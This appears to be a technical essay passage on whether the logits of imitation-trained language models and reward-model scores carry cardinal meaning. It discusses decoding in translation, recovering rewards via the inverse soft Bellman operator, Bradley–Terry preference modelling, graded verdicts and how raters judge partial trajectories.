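Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, had already defended the probabilistic reading against the problem with searching. (MAP decoding means picking the most probable output.) They argue that a single output is a poor guide to a distribution spread over a vast number of sentences. Suppose a network spreads 99% of its probability evenly over 10,000 good translations, so that each has a probability of 0.000099, and gives the empty translation 0.0002. The empty translation is the most probable of these outputs, but it would appear only about once in 5,000 samples.

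Their measurements are consistent with this. They trained networks to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 translations of each sentence. For nearly half of the English sentences in a news test, all 1,000 German translations were different. For both English to German and German to English, the sampled translations covered less than 10% of the total probability on average. Some sentences produced empty translations, but only about 1.2 times in 1,000 for those sentences. The samples resembled human translations fairly closely in length and word choice, while beam search usually gave translations that were too short.

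Eikema and Aziz therefore recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, a rule that uses the whole distribution. The system samples several translations, measures how similar each is to all the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. It almost never returns an empty translation, because an empty translation resembles none of the others. With 30 samples per sentence, the rule scored 31.5 on the English–German news test, compared with 20.5 for a single sample and 34.9 for beam search. For Sinhala and Nepali, it averaged 26.0 and beam search averaged 24.3. These scores are from METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference. The rule had some advantage because it also used METEOR to measure similarity.

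Minimum Bayes risk decoding depends on how often the model samples each translation, and therefore on the gaps between logits. Doubling every logit would leave the greedy translation unchanged, but it would change the samples and could change which translation minimum Bayes risk decoding selects. If the gaps carried no information, as the ordinal reading implies, it would be hard to explain why this method could match or beat beam search.

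Huang and Yuan reply that the true distribution should be concentrated on a few translations, so a network that spreads its probability thinly must be wrong. They print ten German translations of "Orlando Bloom and Miranda Kerr still love each other", which differ only in word order or in the word for "each other". This is good evidence that they are right about short sentences. Across the 500 test sentences, however, the human translations scored only about 42 against one another, which suggests that translators often word longer sentences quite differently. Huang and Yuan are right that a perfectly accurate network would never rank an empty translation first, but in the example with 10,000 good translations, an error of 0.0002 is enough to put the empty translation first.

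The poor samples are harder to explain. They scored 5.4 against a reference, but if the network had learned the human distribution, they would have scored about as well as one translator does against another, which is around 42.

Part of the explanation is probably label smoothing, a common adjustment to training that Huang and Yuan applied with a strength of 0.1. It trains the network to give the demonstrated token a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1 and to spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. This often improves translations chosen by greedy or beam search. But when sampled, a network that learned these targets perfectly would draw a random token one time in ten, and only about 7% of its 25-token sentences would contain no random tokens.

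The same calculation fits the effect of temperature. With 37,000 tokens in the vocabulary, smoothing gives each irrelevant token a probability of about 0.0000027. At a temperature of 0.75, the combined share of these tokens falls from 10% to about 0.16%, and about 96% of 25-token sentences would contain none of them. In the experiment, that temperature raised BLEU from 5.4 to 18.3. Smoothing also sets a minimum probability for the empty translation, because the end-of-sentence token receives its share at the first step. The log10 of this minimum is −5.6, far above the −18.4 of the human translations, and the network's value for the empty translation was higher still, at −4.3.

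Label smoothing would explain the contrast between sampling and greedy choice without reference to utility. It multiplies every frequency by 0.9 and adds the same small amount to each, which preserves their order. Greedy choice therefore still picks the most frequent token, but sampling uses probabilities that are deliberately wrong. Smoothing also complicates the comparison with the dual probabilities. Huang and Yuan turned it off when they trained the MABE networks because it is incompatible with learning values. If the dual probabilities came from one of those networks, the rise from 5.4 to 20.0 reflects the missing smoothing as well as the new formula.

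Smoothing can't be the whole explanation. Eikema and Aziz trained the networks they sampled from without it, and on the German news test a single sample still scored 20.5, compared with 34.9 for beam search. They expected a gap, because a sample is drawn to inspect the distribution, not to find a good translation. But a gap this large also suggests that the networks modelled human translation inaccurately. The gap was much smaller on sentences from the same sources as the training data, 15.3 against 19.5, so part of the error may come from applying the networks to unfamiliar text.

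A more direct test would be to train the same network by maximum likelihood with and without smoothing, then compare sampling, greedy choice and the dual probabilities on each version. If unsmoothed samples came close to the human score, that would resolve most of the puzzle. If they stayed far below it, Huang and Yuan would be right that the softmax probabilities are poor estimates. That still wouldn't show that the scores are ordinal, because inaccurate values can still lie on a cardinal scale.

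*Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a study of how to adapt and use pretrained language models, agrees with Eikema and Aziz that critics should judge a network by its whole distribution. Even though the top output has low probability, the study still examines what causes bad outputs to rank first and whether searching for probable outputs can be useful.

Current language models are far larger than these translation networks, and developers usually train them further on comparisons or rewards after they have learned to imitate text. This further training changes the logits for reasons unrelated to how often people write each token, so good samples from a finished chatbot would not show that imitation alone had produced accurate probabilities. A fair repetition of the experiment would have to use a model trained only to imitate.

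## Whether a reward function can be read out of any learned score

Huang and Yuan regard the logits of an imitating network as a utility that involves no reward. Other researchers argue that a reward is implicit, because training on demonstrations produces a Q-function, and from any Q-function we can calculate the rewards that would have produced it. If they are right, the logits are expected returns and have the same cardinal meaning as the values in the cake problem.

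### Running the Bellman equation backwards

The calculation starts from an agent that acts partly at random. Besides its rewards, it receives a bonus for the entropy of its choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and 0.69 when it is equally likely to take either of two. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the agent does best by sampling its action from a softmax of its Q-values at temperature 1. These Q-values, which include the bonuses it expects later as well as the rewards, form a soft Q-function.

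Being in a state s is then worth

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a

If the two actions in a state score 4 and 2, the state is worth 4.13, which is the agent's average score there (3.76) plus the entropy of its choice (0.37).

In the soft Bellman equation, V takes the place of the highest next score, so Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the average V of the possible next states. Moving one term to the other side gives the reward:

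r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the average of V(s′) over possible next states s′

This formula is the inverse soft Bellman operator. It turns any set of scores into a set of rewards, wherever the scores came from.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) presents an imitation algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of finding a reward function that explains a demonstrator's behaviour. Earlier methods adjust the reward until the demonstrator earns more of it than the current policy does, then train a new policy on that reward. Repeating these two steps often makes training unstable. *IQ-Learn* proves that, for a fixed policy, reward functions and soft Q-functions correspond one to one. Since a Q-function also determines a policy through softmax, the algorithm can search over Q-functions alone. It raises the recovered rewards along the demonstrations and lowers the value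 of the starting states, so raising every score equally does not improve its objective. It can also penalize large rewards.

Given a single demonstration, the method scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid task, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 645 for the best of three other methods. On Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards, which the algorithm had never received. This correlation doesn't depend on the choice of zero and unit, but it falls if one set of numbers is a strongly curved function of the other. The rewards recovered on Hopper were therefore nearly right in a cardinal sense. But Hopper comes with a reward function, and the demonstrator was good at earning that reward. For translation, nobody has a true reward to compare with the recovered one.

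### Logits as soft Q-values

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models. They start from a version of inverse reinforcement learning that needs only a fixed set of demonstrations and looks for the scores that maximize the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over all demonstrated tokens. Under softmax, a token's score minus V(s) is the logarithm of its probability, so ordinary next-token training already maximizes this sum. They conclude that the logits of any model trained this way are a soft Q-function, and they call the reward recovered from these logits the endogenous reward.

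*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for fine-tuning on demonstrations. If the discount factor is 1 and the rewards are not penalized, IQ-Learn's objective equals the log-likelihood of the demonstrated text.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, study language models trained on comparisons by direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model without first fitting a separate reward model. They prove that rewards and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one to one in text generation. They conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. This holds even for a model that has random parameters and has not been trained on any demonstrations.

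Rewards correspond to logits, which training doesn't fully determine. Suppose a network scores action A at 2 and action B at 1, and the discount factor is 1. After A, the agent has two further actions that both score 0, and after B, it has two that both score 3. The process then ends. The state after A is worth log 2, or 0.69, and the state after B is worth 3.69. The recovered rewards are therefore 2 − 0.69 = 1.31 for A and 1 − 3.69 = −2.69 for B.

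If we subtract 3 from both logits in the state after B, the agent still chooses evenly between the two actions there and still chooses A over B as often as before. But the value of that state falls to 0.69, and the recovered reward for B rises to 0.31.

| Logits after B | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for the step after B | Total through A | Total through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1.31 | −2.69 | 3 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
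| 0 and 0 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 1.31 | 0.31 |

The immediate reward for A is 4 higher than that for B before the change and only 1 higher after it, while the totals stay the same. This is potential-based shaping. The state after B has a potential of 3, which is added to the reward for entering it and subtracted from the reward for leaving it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to all of a state's logits always works this way. The likelihood of the demonstrations doesn't depend on these constants, so both the constants and the rewards for single tokens are by-products of how training happened to go.

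A convention can settle the matter, and IQ-Learn supplies one through its penalty, which can favour rewards with small squares. Along the path through B, the squared rewards add up to about 16 in the upper row of the table and 0.1 in the lower, so a penalty on squares would select the lower row. But the method imposes this choice, so it isn't evidence of what the demonstrators wanted. Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the recovered reward can't be much less accurate than the imitating policy. That proof requires a penalty that curves upwards, like the one on squares, but their proof about fine-tuning assumes no penalty, so the two results don't combine into a guarantee about ordinary fine-tuning.

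Another convention subtracts V(s) from every logit in each state, which makes each token's reward equal to its log-probability. Li, Vu and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both use a version that also subtracts the log-probability a reference model gives the same token. This reward can single out errors. Rafailov and colleagues altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The altered words received lower rewards, and the rewards for the other words changed little. Li, Vu and colleagues changed the multiplier in an overtime pay calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. Both examples were hand-picked, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

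### The reward of a complete answer

The arbitrary constants largely cancel when we add up the rewards for a whole answer. With a discount factor of 1, the recovered reward for a token is

log-probability of the token + V(text before the token) − V(text after the token)

The V terms in the middle of the answer cancel, as with any potential, and if V is 0 at the end, only the V of the prompt remains. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore find that the reward for a complete answer is its log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, so the more probable answer has the higher reward.

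For Huang and Yuan's German translation network, the empty translation's natural log-probability was on average about 32 higher than the human translation's. The recovered reward for writing nothing is therefore, absurdly, higher than the reward for translating the sentence correctly by the same amount.

Part of this may be due to errors in the network's probabilities, such as those from label smoothing. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the recovered reward predicts the demonstrators' preferences between answers well if the network's log-probabilities are close to the demonstrators'. The prediction error cannot exceed 1, so their bound on it is informative only when it is below 1. For a 25-token answer at temperature 1, that requires the network's probability for every token in every context to be within about 8% of the true one.

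Perfect probabilities would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose people answer a question with a bare "Yes" 10% of the time and with a helpful paragraph 90% of the time, and that the paragraph has a million equally common wordings. The log-probability of "Yes" is −2.3, and that of each paragraph is −13.9. The recovered reward therefore puts "Yes" 11.6 units above any of the paragraphs, even though people usually prefer to write a paragraph. An agent that maximizes the reward plus the entropy bonus will still write paragraphs 90% of the time, because the bonus for choosing among a million wordings offsets their lower reward, but an agent that maximizes the reward alone will always say "Yes". The recovered reward explains the demonstrators' behaviour only in combination with the assumed bonus for randomness.

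Li, Vu and colleagues saw a similar effect in training. They fine-tuned four language models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on rewards recovered from the fine-tuned models. GPT-4o judged the resulting models' answers against those of the fine-tuned models on three sets of prompts. When the reward was the log-probability alone, the further-trained models won less than half the comparisons in 11 of the 12 cases, and win rates across all 12 ranged from 40.3% to 50.6%. The log-probability of a token is never positive, so this reward favours short answers.

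Their best method subtracts the log-probability that the same model gave each token halfway through fine-tuning, and it gave win rates between 55.2% and 66.8%. The subtraction removes the advantage of short answers, but it also means that a token earns a high reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable. That is evidently a useful signal, but it isn't the reward that the equivalence with IQ-Learn identifies. The recovered reward with its V terms left in gave win rates between 51.8% and 63.5%. In theory, this reward differs from the log-probability only by shaping, so both have the same best policy, but that doesn't guarantee the same results from a training run that stops well short of the best policy.

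Li, Xu and colleagues report more favourable results. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. They added up the rewards recovered from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each answer and picked the answer with the higher total. This method was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model trained on human preferences. Its advantage came from ordinary chat, where it scored 84.7% against 69.5%. It did worse than the trained model in mathematics, code and safety, and it scored 49.4% on the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard, no better than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was also already tuned to follow instructions, so the test doesn't show what the model would have learned from imitating text alone.

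The recovered reward also depends on the instructions in the prompt. With an instruction to write in an academic style, the reward was higher for the preferred answer in 76.9% of academic pairs but only 52.6% of entertainment pairs. With an instruction to write in an entertaining style, the figures were 30.4% and 72.1%. If the logits contain a reward, it is different for each instruction and favors text that fits that instruction.

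Li, Xu and colleagues then used the recovered reward to train the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In what they describe as initial results, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In one printed example, the original model produces nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. Since the reward is higher for probable answers, the training may have worked much as greedy choice does for the translation network, by removing unlikely tokens that make an answer go wrong. Comparing the trained model with the original run greedily would show how much of the gain remains.

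They also offer a theoretical reason to expect a gain. Their upper bound on the loss from imitation grows with the square of the answer's length, while their bound after training on the recovered reward grows only in proportion to length. These are only upper bounds, so the actual loss may not be lower after that training.

Searching too widely for high-reward answers can make the answers worse. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts and showed that beam search on its probabilities is equivalent to searching for a high total reward. With GPT-4 as the judge, a beam of five improved the win rate against the preferred human-labelled summaries by 10–15%. Wider beams lowered the win rate again and produced much longer summaries, whereas wide beams in translation tend to produce too little text.

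Another way to use a language model as a judge is to show it an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability of "Yes" as the score. Li, Xu and colleagues present this as a special case of their formula, but the prompt now contains the answer, so the constant can differ between answers and no longer cancels. Suppose that after one answer "Yes" has a logit of 4 and "No" a logit of 2, and after another both have a logit of 5. The probability of "Yes" is 0.88 for the first answer and 0.50 for the second. The recovered reward for a one-token reply is the logit itself, so the first answer gets 4 and the second gets 5, which reverses the ranking. The probability is the sensible measure here, and getting it from the formula requires dropping the constant.

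Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, accept that logits are soft Q-values but object that the reward recovered from them measures how likely a piece of reasoning is, rather than whether it is sound. They sample several solutions to a problem, keep those that pass a check, and add a term to the reward that favours agreement with the solutions they kept. This term has the form of potential-based shaping, which they say preserves the optimal policies. If so, it can guide training but can't make a sound argument beat a more probable unsound one. Any such correction must come from another part of the method, such as the check on solutions, which adds information that the logits did not supply.

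### The objection that every score fits some reward

All these results rely on converting scores into rewards, which is always possible. In the cake problem, we invented scores of 100 for abstaining and 7 for eating when the agent is healthy, and kept the value of illness at −3. Solving the ordinary Bellman equation for the reward, with the highest next score in place of V, gives 100 − 0.8 × 100 = 20 for each step of abstaining and 7 − 0.8 × (½ × 100 + ½ × −3) = −31.8 for eating. With these rewards, 100 and 7 are exactly the Bellman values, but the rewards only restate the scores we invented.

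The conversion also depends on assumptions that the scores don't supply. Here are the rewards for actions A and B from the earlier example, with logits of 3 and 3 after B, under different assumptions:

| Discount factor | Value of the next state | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ignored | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | V, with the entropy bonus | 1.65 | −0.85 |
| 1 | V, with the entropy bonus | 1.31 | −2.69 |
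| 1 | highest score, no bonus | 2 | −2 |

Anyone who reports a recovered reward has chosen one of these rows or a similar one. The assumed temperature again sets the unit. Assuming a temperature of 2 instead of 1 for the same choice frequencies doubles the contribution of each log-probability to the reward.

Li, Xu and colleagues come close to this objection when they explain why repeating their method brings no further improvement. A policy trained on the recovered reward is already optimal for the reward one would extract from it. The same reasoning would apply to a policy that had learned to write nonsense.

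Rohin Shah raised a similar objection in a debate about AI alignment in 2018. According to coherence arguments, such as the money pump, an agent that avoids certain self-defeating choices must act as if it maximized expected utility. Some people had inferred from this that a highly capable AI system would pursue goals. Shah answered that any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function, if the function can range over whole histories of the world. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes a function that gives 1 to histories in which it always twitches and 0 to all others. Knowing that such a function exists adds nothing to what we have already observed about the robot.

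### Predicting behaviour when conditions change

The best reply to the objection is that some rewards can be used to predict choices. The Bellman values of 0 for abstaining and −0.2 for eating give back the original rewards of 0 and 1, while the invented scores give 20 and −31.8. Both sets of rewards explain why the agent abstains when eating carries a 50% chance of illness. If the chance drops to 10%, the agent should eat under the original rewards, as we saw earlier. Under the rewards from the invented scores, eating has a value of 40 and abstaining 100, so the agent should still abstain. Watching a demonstrator who faces the lower risk would therefore test a recovered reward. A reward that passed would contain more information than the frequencies we derived it from, and its gaps could be interpreted in terms of the risks that the demonstrator accepts.

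How far demonstrations determine such predictions depends on what we assume about the demonstrator. Skalse and colleagues work out what an unlimited amount of data would leave open in a known environment:

| What we know | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| The Bellman value or the soft Q-function | How an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| The policy of a demonstrator who follows softmax at a known temperature | The same, and potential-based shaping |
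| That demonstrator's recorded behaviour | The same, and the rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
| The policy of a demonstrator who takes all the optimal actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| That demonstrator's recorded behaviour | The same, and nearly everything about states the demonstrator never visits |

A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward function than a perfect one, who shows only which actions are best. If mistakes become rarer at a known rate as they get worse, their frequency shows how bad they are. But this extra information comes from the assumption about mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely follow either model exactly. The assumption also fails when a less frequent choice isn't a mistake, as when a translator writes "Couch" 30% of the time.

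Even complete knowledge of the Q-function may not be enough to predict behaviour in a new environment. Suppose the reward for eating can depend on whether the agent falls ill. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a reward of 1 in either case fits the Bellman value of −0.2, and so does a reward of −9 for staying well and 11 for falling ill, because both average 1. In a new environment where the risk of illness is 10%, the second pair averages −7, and the agent should not eat the cake. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old Q-function perfectly can have any average in the new environment.

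The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the action. If they depend only on the state and the action, the Q-function determines them uniquely, provided we know the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues also suggest reducing the ambiguity by collecting data in more than one environment. For example, if the average reward for eating is 1 at both a 50% and a 10% risk of illness, the reward must be 1 whether or not illness follows. Garg and colleagues list the recovered rewards' dependence on the environment as a limitation of IQ-Learn, since it prevents a simple transfer to a different environment.

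In text, each token leads to exactly one next state. This removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the reply to the triviality objection hard to test, because the result of adding a token can't be varied. One could instead change other conditions, for instance by giving translators a strict word limit so that the text ends sooner than usual. If a reward recovered from their unrestricted translations predicted which words they would leave out, and did so better than the network's probabilities alone, it would be reasonable to call it a reward. The benchmark results for the endogenous reward don't test this, because they show only that people often prefer the more probable of two answers.

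## What scores fitted to comparisons measure

Further training adds and averages a reward model's scores as if they were the rewards in the cake problem. But the raters only said which of two answers they preferred, so anything the scores measure beyond those preferences depends on an assumption about how raters make mistakes.

### From verdicts to numbers

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the assumption. Every answer has a fixed true score, but each rater perceives it with a personal error and picks the answer that looks better to them. If the true scores are r₁ and r₂ and the rater's errors are e₁ and e₂, the rater picks the first answer when r₁ + e₁ is greater than r₂ + e₂, which means e₂ − e₁ is less than r₁ − r₂. The probability of picking the first answer therefore depends on how the errors are distributed.

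Suppose the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Then the difference between two independent errors follows what statisticians call a logistic distribution, and

probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option case of Luce's rule. If the errors are normally distributed, so is their difference, and the result is Thurstone's model. Fitting either model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The table converts frequencies into gaps between scores, using a standard normal distribution for Thurstone's model.

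| Raters who prefer the first answer | Bradley–Terry gap | Thurstone gap | Thurstone gap, rescaled so that 73% gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.28 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.33 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.09 | 5.0 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

For preference rates up to about 90%, the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models differ by little more than the choice of unit. They diverge at higher rates, but it is hard to find out which is right. If raters prefer a to b 90% of the time and b to c 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that they will prefer a to c 98.8% of the time, and Thurstone predicts 99.5%. Telling these predictions apart would take about a thousand judgments between a and c.

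In both models, the spread of the raters' errors sets the unit. If a company replaces careful raters with hurried ones whose errors are twice as large, a 90% majority for the better answer falls to 75%, and the gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.1. Shrinking every gap in proportion would matter little, because the unit is arbitrary. But the formula assumes the same spread of errors for every pair of answers, and some differences are much easier to notice than others. Suppose two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, and 99% of raters prefer the one without it. Two other answers recommend different doses of a drug, and only 73% of raters notice that one dose is dangerous. The fitted gap is 4.6 for the spelling mistake and 1 for the dose.

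### One verdict per pair

Chatbot leaderboards also use the Bradley–Terry model, but they have far more comparisons per item than reward modelling does. Sun and colleagues cite one that ranked 130 language models from 1.7 million votes, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison. A set of 40,000 comparisons then contains 80,000 answers, and even a judge who never made a mistake would need more than a million comparisons to sort them.

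With one verdict per pair, every pair is unanimous. If each answer had its own freely adjustable score, a gap of 5 would make the recorded verdict 99.3% probable and a gap of 10 would make it 99.995% probable, so a larger gap would always fit better. Adding raters doesn't change this if they all agree. If they always rank three answers in the order a, b, c and compare each pair equally often, a gap of 5 between a and b and 10 between b and c fits exactly as well as the reverse, and doubling both gaps fits better.

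Scores stay finite mainly because the network gives similar answers similar scores, though developers can also stop training early or penalize large scores. The network converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from it. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the fitted gaps between scores approach the true gaps, assuming that the true score is a smooth function of the embedding and that lopsided pairs are rare.

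The frequency of 73% in the table then describes a class of pairs that the network can't distinguish, so the unit depends on what the network can detect. Suppose raters always prefer correct sums to incorrect ones. The network can't check arithmetic, but in its training data the longer of two answers is correct 73% of the time. It will score longer answers 1 unit higher, just as it would if the raters had been unsure.

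Like demonstrations, comparisons between answers to the same question do not determine the per-context constant. The network still places each question's answers at some position on the scale, but that position is not based on any rater's judgement.

Raters could determine these constants by comparing answers to different questions. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for another reason, which is that raters make fewer mistakes when the answers differ more in quality, and random answers to different questions tend to differ more than two answers to the same question. In an example where quality follows a bell curve, raters' accuracy rises from 67% to 84% when the variance of quality is ten times as large. In simulations, comparisons across questions produced better reward models, especially where the two answers to each question were similar in quality.

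The raters in those simulations were existing reward models, which can score any answer to any question. A person may have no opinion on whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre review of a contract. If the reward models were themselves fitted only to comparisons between answers to the same question, their comparisons across questions depended on a constant added to each question's scores, which human judgements had not determined.

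### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that many uses of a reward model require only order consistency, which means that the fitted scores put any two answers in the same order as the true scores. The gaps between the scores don't have to be correct. An ordinal utility is therefore enough for best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score.

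The Bradley–Terry model is fitted to predict the probability of every verdict, not just which answer is more likely to win. As a simpler alternative, Sun and colleagues split each pair, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the question and a single answer. The classifier's logit serves as the score. It estimates the log-odds that an answer beats a randomly chosen opponent, so the gaps between scores depend on which answers are used as opponents.

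For example, suppose half of the opponents have a Bradley–Terry score of 0 and the other half a score of 10. Answers with scores of 1, 3 and 5 then win about 37%, 48% and 50% of their comparisons, so their logits are −0.55, −0.09 and 0. The order is correct, but the two equal gaps of 2 become gaps of 0.46 and 0.09. However, the classifier's scores have a fixed zero. If raters compare only answers to the same question, a score of 0 means an answer beats half of the other answers to that question. An average answer to an easy question and an average answer to a hard one both get 0, even if one is excellent and the other useless.

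Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 experiments. Six language models answered questions from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models took the place of human raters, and the experiments made between 5% and 38% of their verdicts wrong. Each newly fitted reward model then picked the answer it scored highest out of 500, and the existing reward model graded that answer. Classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong verdicts rose, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the verdicts were wrong.

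Picking the best of 500 uses only the ranking, so these results don't show whether either method gets the gaps between scores right. The final grading depends on those gaps because it averages the existing reward model's scores over many questions. If one method gains a lot on a few questions and another gains a little on most of them, which one has the higher average can depend on how the grader spaces its scores. If the grader was fitted to comparisons, its spacing would come from the same kind of assumption that the experiment was meant to examine.

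### Asking how much better

Raters can also say how much better an answer is, for instance by choosing among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers have used such grades, in each case with numbers they picked by hand. The makers of Llama 2 subtracted a margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the gap between the two answers' scores before computing the probability of the verdict. Another team counted stronger verdicts two or three times. A third replaced the verdicts with probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those probabilities correspond to score gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, so by choosing the probabilities the team also chose the gap for each grade.

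Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data. Their model places these cut-offs on the scale of score gaps and assumes that raters judge each gap with a logistic error. Suppose cut-offs at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 separate five verdicts, from "much worse" to "much better". If one answer scores 1 higher than another, raters will call it "much better" 27% of the time, "better" 35% of the time, and give one of the other three verdicts 38% of the time.

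Graded verdicts provide information that plain verdicts can't, however many are collected. If everyone calls the answer without the spelling mistake "better" but nobody calls it "much better", the best-fitting gap is 1.25, halfway between the two cut-offs. With plain verdicts, it would be infinite. People who give graded verdicts also rank improvements by size, as the doctor did when she compared moves between cities, so their verdicts are evidence about strength of preference.

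The unit of the scores is still not fixed, however. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model can place every pair within the right cut-offs, stretching all the scores and cut-offs together always improves the fit, so training needs a penalty to keep the numbers finite. Stretching doesn't change the ratios between gaps, but those ratios depend on whether raters use the grades consistently, and "much better" may mean something different for recipes than for medical advice. The top grade also has no upper limit, so on its own it can't distinguish a large improvement from an enormous one.

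On new data, the fitted models predicted about 85% of the grades to within one level. This is good evidence that the models distinguish large improvements from small ones. It is weaker evidence for the exact spacing between scores, because predicting "better" when the rater said "significantly better" counts as a success.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each of several ratings. The probability that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 1, perhaps because raters disagree about a joke in it, while a plainer answer always gets a 5. The answer with the joke wins 60% of the time, but its average rating is only 4. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, because it assumes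 that every answer's distribution has the same shape and differs only in position.

Even with the extra detail, comparisons determine only the order of the ratings. Training depends on which of two ratings is higher, so squaring the ratings would leave the probability of every verdict unchanged. To tie the ratings to absolute quality, the paper adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which shift each answer's probabilities towards the matching part of the scale. An answer labelled good should then get a high rating whatever the question, which addresses the problem of the open constants. Averaging the ratings into one score would still assume equal steps between them.

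The best version averaged 74.2 on four reward-model benchmarks, against 71.3 for GPT-4o, the highest-scoring public model in the comparison. The quality labels changed the averages by no more than 0.7 points in either direction, which is unsurprising because picking the better of two answers takes only a ranking. The labels would matter more for deciding whether an answer is good enough to send, which accuracy at picking the better answer doesn't measure.

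### What raters of an unfinished task compare

When the option is a stretch of behaviour, such as a short clip of a robot, what raters are judging is also unclear. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, distinguish three possibilities. Raters may add up the reward within the clip, called the partial return. They may add to this the reward they expect after the clip ends, which gives the bootstrapped return. Or they may judge the decisions by their cumulative advantage, which is the sum of each action's Bellman value minus the best available in that state. This sum is zero if every decision is perfect and negative otherwise.

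Three one-step clips of the healthy agent in the cake problem show how much this matters:

| Clip | Partial return | Bootstrapped return | Cumulative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eats and stays well | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Eats and falls ill | 1 | 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4 | −0.2 |

Someone who judges by partial return prefers both clips of eating to the clip of abstaining. Someone who judges by advantage prefers abstaining and doesn't care whether the agent was lucky. Someone who judges by bootstrapped return ranks the lucky eater first, the abstainer second and the unlucky eater last. Depending on whose choices it was fitted to, a score would measure reward, the quality of decisions or total prospects, and we couldn't tell which from the numbers alone.

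Developers usually assume that raters compare clips by partial return, the reward earned within each clip. If raters also consider the future, the fitted "reward" already contains later rewards, and an agent trained on it counts them again at every step. Suppose a robot earns 10 for each parcel it delivers and then needs five steps to get back to the door with the next one. With a discount factor of 0.8, raters who look ahead value a clip of the robot delivering a parcel at 13.6, taking its first step back at 4.4, and waiting at the door with a parcel at 10.8. With these values as rewards, a full round of six steps averages 8.3 per step while waiting earns 10.8 per step, so the robot will wait at the door and never deliver anything.

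Assuming that people compare clips by advantage has a different weakness, which Marklund and Van Roy illustrate with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, close to the treasure, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. A program that assumes advantage, and that the person knows the real layout, can fit this choice only with a large reward on the left. A program that assumes bootstrapped return learns separate functions for the reward and for the person's expectations about the future, so it can fit the preference with a mistaken expectation and still get the reward right.

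Bootstrapped return is also the safest assumption if the developer isn't sure how raters judge clips. It covers raters who consider only the reward so far, because they can be modelled as expecting none afterwards. It also works for raters who judge by advantage, as long as they understand the environment. Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who had the same goal. One of them believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. After about 15,000 comparisons of short clips, the method had recovered the shared reward from either person's choices, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster from pairs of clips that ended in the same place, because the expected future reward is then equal and cancels out.

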